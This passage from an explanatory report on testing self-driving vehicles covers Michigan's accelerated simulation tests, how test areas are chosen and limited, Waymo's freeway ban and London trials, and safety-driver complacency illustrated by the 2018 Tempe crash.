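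DeKort has a commercial interest here because he founded Dactle, a company that promotes aerospace simulation. Evans mentions this, but also notes that DeKort won public-service awards for exposing what he said were serious flaws in equipment for coastguard vessels.

The claim about learning from crashes is the weakest part of the argument. A safety driver can intervene, and engineers can then simulate what would have happened otherwise, as Waymo does. DeKort also told the Kansas committee that the industry's approach would never produce autonomous systems, but Waymo now runs thousands of cars without safety drivers. The company told Axios that, over 127 million miles, its cars had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have had.

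DeKort's demand that a company justify each road test is much stronger. A developer should be able to say what it hopes to learn from a drive and why it cannot learn it in private. Stefano Longo of Cranfield University, whom Evans asked to reply, did not really disagree. He said Cranfield was already doing more simulation because real-world scenarios are infinite, and he doubted that DeKort was working very differently. He estimated that engineers could at the time predict about 80% of hazards and needed to reach 99.9%.

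An infinite number of scenarios is a problem for simulation too. DeKort gives the example of a tourist whose clothes have a weave new to the car's sensors. A simulator could show the ADS thousands of fabrics, but somebody or something must first add the right one. A movie set has a similar weakness, because the cyclist is an actor who knows the car is coming.

### The Michigan tests

Accelerated testing, a more precise alternative to ordinary road mileage, concentrates on dangerous moments instead of waiting for them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents two such tests, designed at the University of Michigan. An independent assessor can run both without knowing how the software works.

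The researchers called the first test the Driver Licensing Test, and renamed it the Behavioral Competency Test in their October 2026 papers. It covers 14 basic skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. To test how the vehicle responds to a car that cuts in, each case has a starting gap and a difference in speed. The researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and worked out how hard the following car would have to brake in each possible case. They dropped cases that needed almost no response and those in which no human driver could have avoided a collision, then sampled most heavily from the most dangerous cases that remained. The vehicle attempts every case three times and fails the skill if it collides once.

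The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a vehicle's crash rate by having it drive laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test facility, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The surrounding cars follow standard models of human driving. Cars that follow these models never crash, so the researchers gave each simulated driver some chance, at each moment, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted these chances until the simulated traffic had roughly the same rate and types of crash as real traffic in Michigan.

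Real traffic there has only about three crashes per million miles, so a faithful simulation would still be very slow. The researchers speed it up with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for having done so. At each critical moment, the software picks the nearby car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. If P is the probability of a lap's events in normal traffic and q is their probability in the test, any crash in that lap counts as P/q of a crash:

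crash rate per lap ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P/q over all the laps that end in a crash

Suppose another driver would pull out in front of the vehicle once in 100,000 opportunities, and the test makes this happen once in 100. Each resulting crash then counts as one thousandth of a crash. On average, the estimate is the same as one from ordinary simulated traffic, but it takes far fewer miles to reach.

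*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases when the person crossed elsewhere. Over about 3,500 laps of the second test, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, around 1,000 times the human rate.

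The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the vehicle stopped at a green light to give way to a car facing a red one, because the software that predicts other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

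A simulator can reveal situations that its builders never listed, provided that ordinary elements can combine to produce them. The Autoware result is also strong evidence for testing in private first, because nobody had to put the software among real pedestrians to discover that it was not ready.

A good result would be harder to trust than this bad one, because it would depend more on several assumptions. The competency test assumes that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The more dangerous the case, the narrower the range of cases that count as similar. The roundabout fault casts doubt on this assumption, since it appeared only when the two cars were in a very specific position. The test also has the other vehicles keep to a set course once the case begins, however the ADS responds.

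The choice of cases can change the result too. Autoware passed six skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, but it went from failing to passing on cut-ins and from passing to failing on the left turn across traffic. The earlier version had 53 left-turn cases and the later one 91, of which only 2.6% ended in a collision. Testers could easily miss a fault that rare with a smaller or different set.

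The correction gives the right crash rate only if P is right. If real drivers pull out ten times as often as the simulated ones, that part of the estimate will be ten times too low. The simulated traffic's crash rate of 2.93 per million miles is close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the researchers used those records to set the error rates, so the match is not independent proof that the simulation is realistic. The method also uses a model of human driving in place of the ADS to choose which car should misbehave, which may result in less testing of situations that are easy for people but hard for the ADS.

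Finally, the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it interpret sensor data, so the test could not have found a failure to recognise a woman with a bicycle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the two main gaps between their simulation and reality are sensor data and realistic human behaviour.

They tried the methods on real vehicles at Mcity, mainly to show that they were practical. A Tesla Model 3 passed all ten cases it attempted, at about 20 miles per hour, with a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. A Lincoln running Autoware drove the physical track among virtual traffic and crashed into some of it, including a virtual car that ran a red light. Ten cases are far too few to say much about the Tesla, but the Lincoln test shows how a track can test real braking and steering without putting anyone in the other cars.

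### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

These methods cannot completely replace testing on public roads. At some point a developer has to find out how strangers respond to the vehicle and whether the simulator predicted those responses correctly. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* describes a 2020 federal panel where Chris Gerdes of Stanford University made this case, saying that engineers would not know how wrong their models were without checks on public roads.

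This establishes that some public exposure is needed, but not how much, or that a vehicle is ready for it. A developer that wants to know how drivers react to long pauses at junctions needs to test at enough junctions to find out, and has no reason to start with a vehicle that hits simulated pedestrians. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told the same panel that development starts with human-driven vehicles recording traffic. Developers then replay and vary the recordings in simulators before they put the software on the road. The ADS is in control among the public only in this last step.

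Testing a self-driving vehicle differs from testing an aircraft mainly because the people nearby are part of what a road test measures, whereas they do not affect the result of a test flight. Engineers also cannot safely infer how a vehicle will behave in conditions between those of two road tests, as they often can with test flights. A small change in another car's position, for example, was enough to leave Autoware stuck in a roundabout. Kalra and Paddock draw a similar contrast with airbags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions.

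Carmakers have long driven disguised prototypes on public roads, but George Nichols, who chaired SAE International's committee on automated driving, told the 2020 panel that trained people controlled the steering, throttle and brakes of those cars.

Developers should still follow the aviation principle of demonstrating basic control where a failure will hurt the fewest people. A car should pass the private tests first, then enter traffic in small steps while engineers compare the results with their predictions. If other drivers behave differently from those in the simulator, the developer should find out why before testing on more roads or with more cars, just as a test crew should explain an unexpected result before flying slower.

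## How is a test area on public roads chosen, limited and enlarged?

A developer of self-driving vehicles needs a test area with other people in it, whereas an aviation inspector can look for one with hardly anybody there. The developer has to choose how many people to expose to risk, on which roads, at what speeds and in what conditions.

### Sites between a private track and an open city

The most private sites resemble towns but have no members of the public on them. Mcity, where the Michigan researchers tested their Tesla and Lincoln, has nearly five lane-miles of road on a 32-acre site, with hydrants and construction barriers. GoMentum Station in California is a former naval weapons station of about 5,000 acres. A local transport official told ENR, a construction magazine, that the station's cracked pavement and faded signs are an advantage because ordinary roads have them too.

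A city can also close a public street for a few hours. This tests how the vehicle handles real kerbs, hills and road markings, but not traffic. A university campus or business park has some ordinary traffic, such as pedestrians and delivery vans, but speeds are low and the landowner can warn regular users or stop the trial.

An instrumented corridor is a public road where the authorities have installed sensors or radio equipment. Virginia designated 70 miles of highway near Washington, D.C., as test corridors and added wireless units to part of Interstate 66. Roadside sensors do not protect anyone on the road, but they can give engineers a record of events that doesn't depend on the test vehicle, which is useful if the vehicle failed to detect something.

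Robotaxi companies mostly use geofenced districts, areas whose boundaries exist only in software. Waymo began its Miami service in a 60-square-mile district and left the international airport for later, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*.

A developer can use several of these sites in sequence. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposed that testing for Singapore start in simulation, move to a proving ground and field tests, and then move to public roads, possibly only in certain areas or conditions. On public roads, the developer would upload driving data almost immediately so that the authorities could monitor the vehicle.

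### What a designer can limit

The boundary on the map is only one of the limits available. Most of the others have some counterpart in flight testing.

| Limit | Hazard it addresses | Nearest aviation counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Layouts the ADS handles badly | Boundary of the flight test area |
| Speed | Severe crashes and too little time to react | Build-up towards a speed limit |
| Hours | Darkness, low sun, crowds | Daylight-only flying |
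| Weather | Poor grip and degraded sensors | Good-visibility rule |
| Fleet size | The same software fault in many vehicles | A separate certificate for each aircraft |
| Pedestrian and cyclist density | Unprotected people close to the vehicle | "Sparsely populated" land |
| Schools | Children running out, stopped school buses | None |
| Rail crossings | Stopping on the track | Distance from busy airports |
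| Mobile coverage | Losing contact with remote staff | Procedure for a lost radio link |
| Safe places to stop | A stranded vehicle in a live lane | Emergency landing sites |
| Emergency access | Blocking an ambulance or entering a police scene | None |

Limits on aviation tests are only loosely comparable to limits on road tests. An aviation limit can move the whole test away from the public, whereas a road limit can only reduce how many people are nearby or how badly a mistake would hurt them. Clearing bystanders from a street would also remove much of what the developer came to test.

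Some of these hazards have caused trouble even in Waymo's mature commercial service. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses with flashing lights, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. A Waymo car also drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. A rule against entering flooded streets or police scenes helps only if the ADS or the operator can locate them.

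A limit can also remove one hazard and add another. Testing late at night avoids crowds but brings darkness and tired drivers. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) examined a month of recorded driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and found that traffic thinned between midnight and 4 a.m. but the probability of a risky event did not fall.

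### A slow street and a fast road

Suppose a developer can test on a slow shopping street with many pedestrians or on a fast suburban road with few. A rough estimate of the danger to pedestrians multiplies four quantities:

deaths per mile = encounters per mile × dangerous failures per encounter × share of those failures the safety driver misses × chance of death at the impact speed

A pedestrian's risk of death can come from a published curve. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) puts the average risk at 10% for an impact at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 75% at 50 mph. The other numbers in this example are invented.

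| | Slow street | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian encounters per mile | 20 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous failures per encounter | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Failures the safety driver misses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Impact speed | 23 mph | 50 mph |
| Chance of death | 10% | 75% |
| Pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles | 10 | 3 |

The safety driver misses more failures on the fast road because there is less time to react. The slow street is still more than three times as dangerous per mile, because the vehicle meets a hundred times as many people there.

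If the developer wants a fixed amount of experience with pedestrians, the comparison reverses and it should test where traffic is slow. A million encounters would take 50,000 miles on the slow street, with an expected 0.005 deaths. On the fast road they would take 5 million miles, with an expected 0.15 deaths, or 30 times as many.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the ADS were five times as likely to fail on the fast road, perhaps because it had to recognise people from further away, that road would be more dangerous per mile as well. The developer doesn't know the failure rate before the test, so it should try a range of values and see whether the choice of road changes. The example also leaves out people in cars, who face more danger on the fast road.

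The curve is uncertain too. It uses impact speed, which is lower than travelling speed if the vehicle brakes first. The journal version, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), uses data from American crashes between 1994 and 1998. IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American insurers, cites more recent German data in which the risk of death reaches 10% only at 56 km/h (about 35 mph). On those figures the slow street would be safer than the table suggests, though German roads and vehicles may not represent American ones.

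### Choosing routes that are safe and informative

An easy test area puts fewer people at risk, but the developer also learns less from it. A vehicle could drive around an empty business park every Sunday for a year without anyone learning how it responds to cyclists. If the developer starts in the busiest part of the city instead, the public is exposed to faults that testing on a quieter street would have revealed.

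Arief and colleagues turned this conflict into a method for choosing where to drive next. They sorted 329 routes into 16 groups and divided the day into eight three-hour periods, which gave 128 possible environments. Their measure of risk was the probability that another road user would be within 10 feet of the vehicle and getting closer. After some randomly chosen drives, the method estimates this risk for every environment and allows the vehicle into environment E only if

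α × estimated risk in E + (1 − α) × z ≤ ξ

where z is the average error in the estimates so far and ξ is the highest risk the tester will accept. The weight α approaches 1 as the error shrinks. From the environments that pass, the method picks the one likely to teach the most, judging by how wrong the estimate there was or how much it has just changed. As the estimates improve, the tester can accept riskier environments.

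In a computer experiment with the Ann Arbor recordings, Arief and colleagues needed 100 deployments to reach their target accuracy, compared with 564 when they chose environments at random. The average risk per deployment was 0.0024 instead of 0.0046. Total exposure, calculated as average risk times the number of deployments, was less than a tenth as large.

The experiment used recordings of ordinary driving and involved no self-driving vehicles. The researchers assumed that an ADS would do at least as well, which a real test would have to establish. They also treated its ability as fixed, although developers keep changing their software.

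The researchers warn of "local confidence", in which testers measure the risk accurately on a few safe routes and assume the result holds everywhere. Their method tended to stay on one group of routes before moving to another, and the error jumped when it moved. The formula does little to prevent this because z reflects only places where the vehicle has already driven, so z can be small while the estimate for an unvisited street is badly wrong. They therefore required at least 100 deployments, because the method would otherwise have stopped after 61. A stronger rule would require some driving in every kind of environment before the developer makes a claim about the whole area.

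The same fault can also have different consequences on different routes. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a drive as movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at a junction or between junctions, above or below 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states, then assumed that the ADS had a 1-in-1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard whenever it needed to brake. The estimated probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%.

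The researchers next allowed this fault in only one braking state at a time. At high speed, overlooking hazards between junctions caused more serious accidents than overlooking them at junctions. At low speed, the reverse was true. One likely reason is that fast-moving cars seldom began braking inside a junction. The recordings contained 2,870 changes from steady driving to braking at high speed between junctions, but only two within a junction.

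A designer who judged a route only by its number of junctions could therefore miss the stretches where an oversight is most likely to cause a serious crash. But the model covers only collisions between cars, and it counts every crash below 34 mph as minor. By Tefft's figures, about a quarter of pedestrians hit at 32 mph would die. Many of the model's failure rates are assumptions, so it is better for comparing routes than for predicting how many crashes a test will cause.

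### What counts as a new area

A change should count as a new area if it alters what the ADS has to recognise, how other people behave, how severe a crash would be or where the vehicle can stop. By this standard, the same street is a new area at night or in heavy rain.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, apply a similar idea to approvals. They derive the tests from the vehicle's ODD, and suggest that a vehicle which fails only in low light might still drive from sunrise to sunset. Adding night driving later would mean passing the tests it had failed. There is some reason to treat dusk separately as well. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London* cites University of Central Florida researchers who found that automated vehicles crashed five times as often as human-driven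 ones in low light, including at dawn and dusk.

The developer does not have to repeat every test. For night driving, it needs to check whether the sensors detect people in dark clothing and cope with headlight glare. Rain affects braking distances as well as sensors. In a new city, the developer has to check road signs, local driving habits, mobile coverage and what emergency vehicles look and sound like. Removing the safety driver also requires new checks, even though the map stays the same. In the invented example, removing the driver would make the slow street 20 times as dangerous, because nobody would catch the failures that the driver used to catch.

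Adding motorways (freeways in the US) to a test area can be a large change, even within one city. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, the company's engineering director, said collisions are more severe there and that construction and police activity can differ. Waymo limited the number of trips at first by admitting only some riders, but it told FOX 11 that there were no limits on which freeway routes its cars could use in Los Angeles.

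Several Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones the following spring. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered another closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

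The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Nobody was hurt, and service on ordinary streets continued. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is a sensible way to shrink a test or service area, because the DMV has closed the roads where the fault matters most and told the company what it has to fix. But an earlier fix did not solve the problem, so the company should also have to show why the new one will.

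### How software enforces a boundary

Engineers build a geofence by marking the roads on a digital map that the vehicle may use, and they can attach conditions such as daylight or dry weather. The route planner searches only those roads. The automated driving system (ADS) locates the vehicle by comparing satellite positioning and sensor data with the map. If a diversion leaves no permitted route, the ADS must request help from remote staff or reach a minimal risk condition before the vehicle crosses the boundary.

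The automated driving system (ADS) has to act well before the vehicle reaches the edge of the test area, because a car at 60 mph travels 88 feet every second. On a motorway, the last permitted exit is in effect the boundary. A weather limit is harder to enforce than a geographic one, because a storm can begin in the middle of a journey. If one does, the ADS has to drive safely in rain heavier than its limit until it finds somewhere to stop. If a map still shows a closed lane as open, the geofence will not keep the vehicle out of it, so the ADS has to recognise the cones and signs itself.

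The software boundary may also be smaller than the legal one. In November 2025 the California DMV opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, but the company gave no timetable for using the new territory, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A company can expand within a large legal area without a regulator reviewing each new district. It can also withdraw quickly, because a map change applies to the whole fleet.

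### The London trials

By November 2026 companies were testing three systems in London, with different limits. Waymo had the largest programme. *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (newmobility.news, 2025) gave Waymo's planned test area as 259 square kilometres, and *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London)* (Highways News) listed the districts involved. Waymo's fleet had reached 100 vehicles by June, according to the London Assembly (2026), the city's elected scrutiny body.

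Waymo first used a closed course, then trained staff drove its cars manually for tens of thousands of miles around London. It used the data to train the ADS in a simulated version of the city. It then announced in April 2026 that the ADS was driving on London's streets, with specialists at the wheel. This sequence let the company learn about local roads before exposing Londoners to the software's mistakes.

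Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reported that Baidu, a Chinese technology company working with Lyft, had about 24 vehicles in one borough, Brent. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in September, but their approval covered only 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, and each had a licensed driver at the wheel. The driver briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration for journalists, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. In Whitehall, one of the cars mistook a parked vehicle for the end of a queue and waited behind it, and could have blocked the road if there had been no safety driver to steer around it.

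Waymo cites its low rate of serious crashes in America as evidence of its safety in London. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that those results would apply to the city's complex roads. The committee is right to want local evidence. Experience in Phoenix should help a car recognise a pedestrian in London, but it is much less useful for learning how London drivers negotiate a street too narrow for two cars to pass. The freeway incidents are another reason for caution, because they were repeated failures on one type of road despite a good overall record.

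The next expansion would be to remove the safety driver. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxi services in May, but no company had used it by September. Waymo had hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of 2026. In November, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* said the company was planning its public launch for the following year.

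## Can a human supervisor make an unproven vehicle safe to test?

Companies usually rely on a safety driver when they take an ADS to a new city, as Waymo and Wayve have done in London. The safety driver has to notice each dangerous failure and respond in time. People get worse at this as failures become rarer, so a more reliable ADS can be more dangerous to test than a less reliable one.

### The supervisor and the ADS as one system

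Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the ADS and its human supervisor as a single system. A crash happens when the ADS fails and the supervisor does not correct it, so

crashes per mile = dangerous failures per mile × share of failures the supervisor does not correct

The supervisor may react too late or do the wrong thing, such as swerving into another car. The total crash rate is a little higher than this product because it also includes crashes the ADS did not cause, such as another driver rear-ending the test car.

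A company that relies on a supervisor should, in Koopman and Osyk's view, have to justify three claims in the safety case for its test programme:

- The supervisor is alert and able to respond in time.
- The supervisor handles failures adequately.
- The ADS fails in a pattern that a person can supervise.

A supervisor has a chance of correcting an ADS that drifts slowly towards the kerb, but nobody could reliably correct one that swerved into oncoming traffic at 45 mph.

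The pattern of failures also affects how alert the supervisor is, as these invented numbers show:

| | Immature ADS | Better ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1 per 100 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Failures the supervisor misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Crashes | 1 per million miles | 1 per 500,000 miles |

The better ADS fails one hundredth as often, but its supervisor is two hundred times as likely to miss each failure, so the crash rate doubles. To keep the crash rate from rising, the supervisor would have to miss no more than 1 failure in 100.

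At an average of 25 mph, the supervisor of the immature ADS has to prevent a crash about once every four hours, and probably corrects many smaller errors in between. The supervisor of the better ADS has to prevent one only about once every 400 hours, or 100 four-hour shifts. After months in which nothing has gone badly wrong, that supervisor may not feel that looking at a phone for a few seconds is dangerous.

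Koopman and Osyk divide the development of an ADS into five regions:

| How often the ADS fails dangerously | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|
| Constantly | Very little; the company should stop the test and go back to development |
| Fairly often | Stay alert, because another failure is probably minutes away, but may tire or respond badly |
| Infrequently | Loses focus, and may respond late or misjudge the situation |
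| Very infrequently, with the ADS detecting most failures itself | Cope even if not fully attentive, provided the warning comes early enough |
| Almost never | Wait in case the ADS is less reliable than the company thinks |

The most dangerous region is the middle one, which Koopman calls the "valley of degraded supervision". There the ADS fails often enough to hurt people, but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. Koopman and Osyk argue that a company needs stricter supervision and continual training at this point. The company may be tempted to relax its supervision instead, because the ADS seems to be working well.

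Their curves use hypothetical data. Rarer failures do not always mean more crashes, even if people miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. The miss rate rose about fourfold, but the tools were 50 times rarer, so the volunteers missed far fewer per image. A safety driver waits much longer between failures than the volunteers did between tools, so attention may decline further. A company would have to measure that decline to know whether its programme was in the valley.

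A supervisor who misses 1 failure in 50 can become at most 50 times worse, by missing every failure, so a large enough improvement in the ADS must reduce the crash rate. If the ADS failed only once in 10 million miles, the test would cause at most one crash in 10 million miles, even if the supervisor missed every failure.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 carried one safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the driver.

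The car was a modified Volvo XC90 on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
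| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
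| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would continue across the road. The software also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect this.

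The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. The safety driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

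Uber had also left her with little backup. It programmed the ADS to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency because a false alarm could have made the car stop violently. The ADS gave no alert when that second began. If it could not avoid the crash after that second, the car would slow only gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched these off whenever the ADS was engaged. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

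Koopman's *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* treats the missing braking functions as a secondary issue because they would only have improved the odds. But every safeguard, including a safety driver, only improves the odds. A backup brake that prevented 17 of every 20 crashes the safety driver missed would cut that part of the crash rate by 85%. The real figure would be lower, because sensors are imperfect and other crashes differ from the one in Tempe, but even a much less effective brake would be worth keeping on.

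About five months before the crash, Uber reduced its crews from two people to one so that it could run more test cars. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The safety driver took over that job, using a simpler tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Koopman and Osyk warn against reducing supervision while the ADS still has dangerous faults, as Uber did.

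Uber's managers had a camera in every car but seldom watched the video. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the safety driver in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the automated driving system engaged, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

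Uber's crash record would not have revealed the problem. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them. A safety driver can watch television for many hours without a crash if the automated driving system does not fail during that time.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against driver complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

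The agency recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks and checking that precautions work. It also recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require developers to submit safety assessments, and evaluate them. It said Arizona should have experts review each company's plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers before allowing a test, and that the association of state motor-vehicle agencies should encourage other states to do the same.

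Koopman considers the company's safety culture more important than one person's behaviour. He argues that people can be expected to become inattentive when they supervise a system that works most of the time, so dismissing one safety driver would not prevent the next death. The NTSB's evidence supports this, since 18 other safety drivers had also used their phones.

Koopman also rejects the argument that one death is minor compared with the roughly 100 people killed on American roads each day. American drivers cover about 500 million miles for each pedestrian death. Test fleets had driven far fewer miles, so a reasonably safe programme would probably have caused no pedestrian deaths.

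### Experiments on attention and takeover

Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for people's tendency to check an automated system too little because it seldom fails. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers also had to notice when the automatic system missed a fault. They caught 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing.

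Trust has a similar effect in cars. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This inattention is difficult to prevent because a safety driver has good reason to trust an ADS that has completed the same route without trouble for weeks.

Many experiments measure how quickly people take control after the car signals them to. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a simulator at Delft University of Technology did a memory task while the car drove itself. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was seven seconds from a collision, a signal prompted them to take over. Each participant did this nine times. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*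 (2025) also used nine takeovers, combining three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks, and recorded eye movements as well as reaction times.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 180 feet in that time. If the Tempe safety driver had taken that long to react after looking up, she could not have stopped the car in time.

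Participants in these experiments know that a takeover request is coming, usually within a minute, whereas a safety driver on the road may wait months for one. A safety driver may also receive no request, because an ADS that misclassifies a pedestrian does not detect its error. The Tempe alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. A trained safety driver who is already watching the road could well react faster than a volunteer busy with a memory task, but takeover times do not measure how often that driver would miss the danger.

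In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. A stationary car or a rubbish bag then appeared in its path, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some apparently saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

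A miss rate of 28% is 14 times the rate assumed for the better ADS in the invented example. Professional safety drivers should do better because they expect a prototype to make mistakes. Waymo's simulations of its Phoenix disengagements and the crash rates of supervised cars in San Francisco both suggest that they do. Supervision can evidently work well, but these results come from particular companies and are not evidence that it works at a company that does not check its safety drivers.

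### Keeping safety drivers alert

SAE International's J3018 gives guidance for testing Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes on public roads with a fallback driver in the vehicle, including how to train the driver and run the test. It does not cover driverless testing or remote supervision. J3018 describes good practice, so a company that follows it still needs evidence that its own safety drivers catch failures.

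**Training** mostly helps people respond correctly once they have noticed a problem. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies that crossed the road. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the automated driving system as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator was watching television, so more practice at braking for pedestrians would not have helped.

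**Shift limits** reduce fatigue. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day. Afterwards it limited drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. These limits are sensible, but the Tempe safety driver had been on duty for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. In the 1993 experiment, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, so attention can drift well before a two-hour stint ends.

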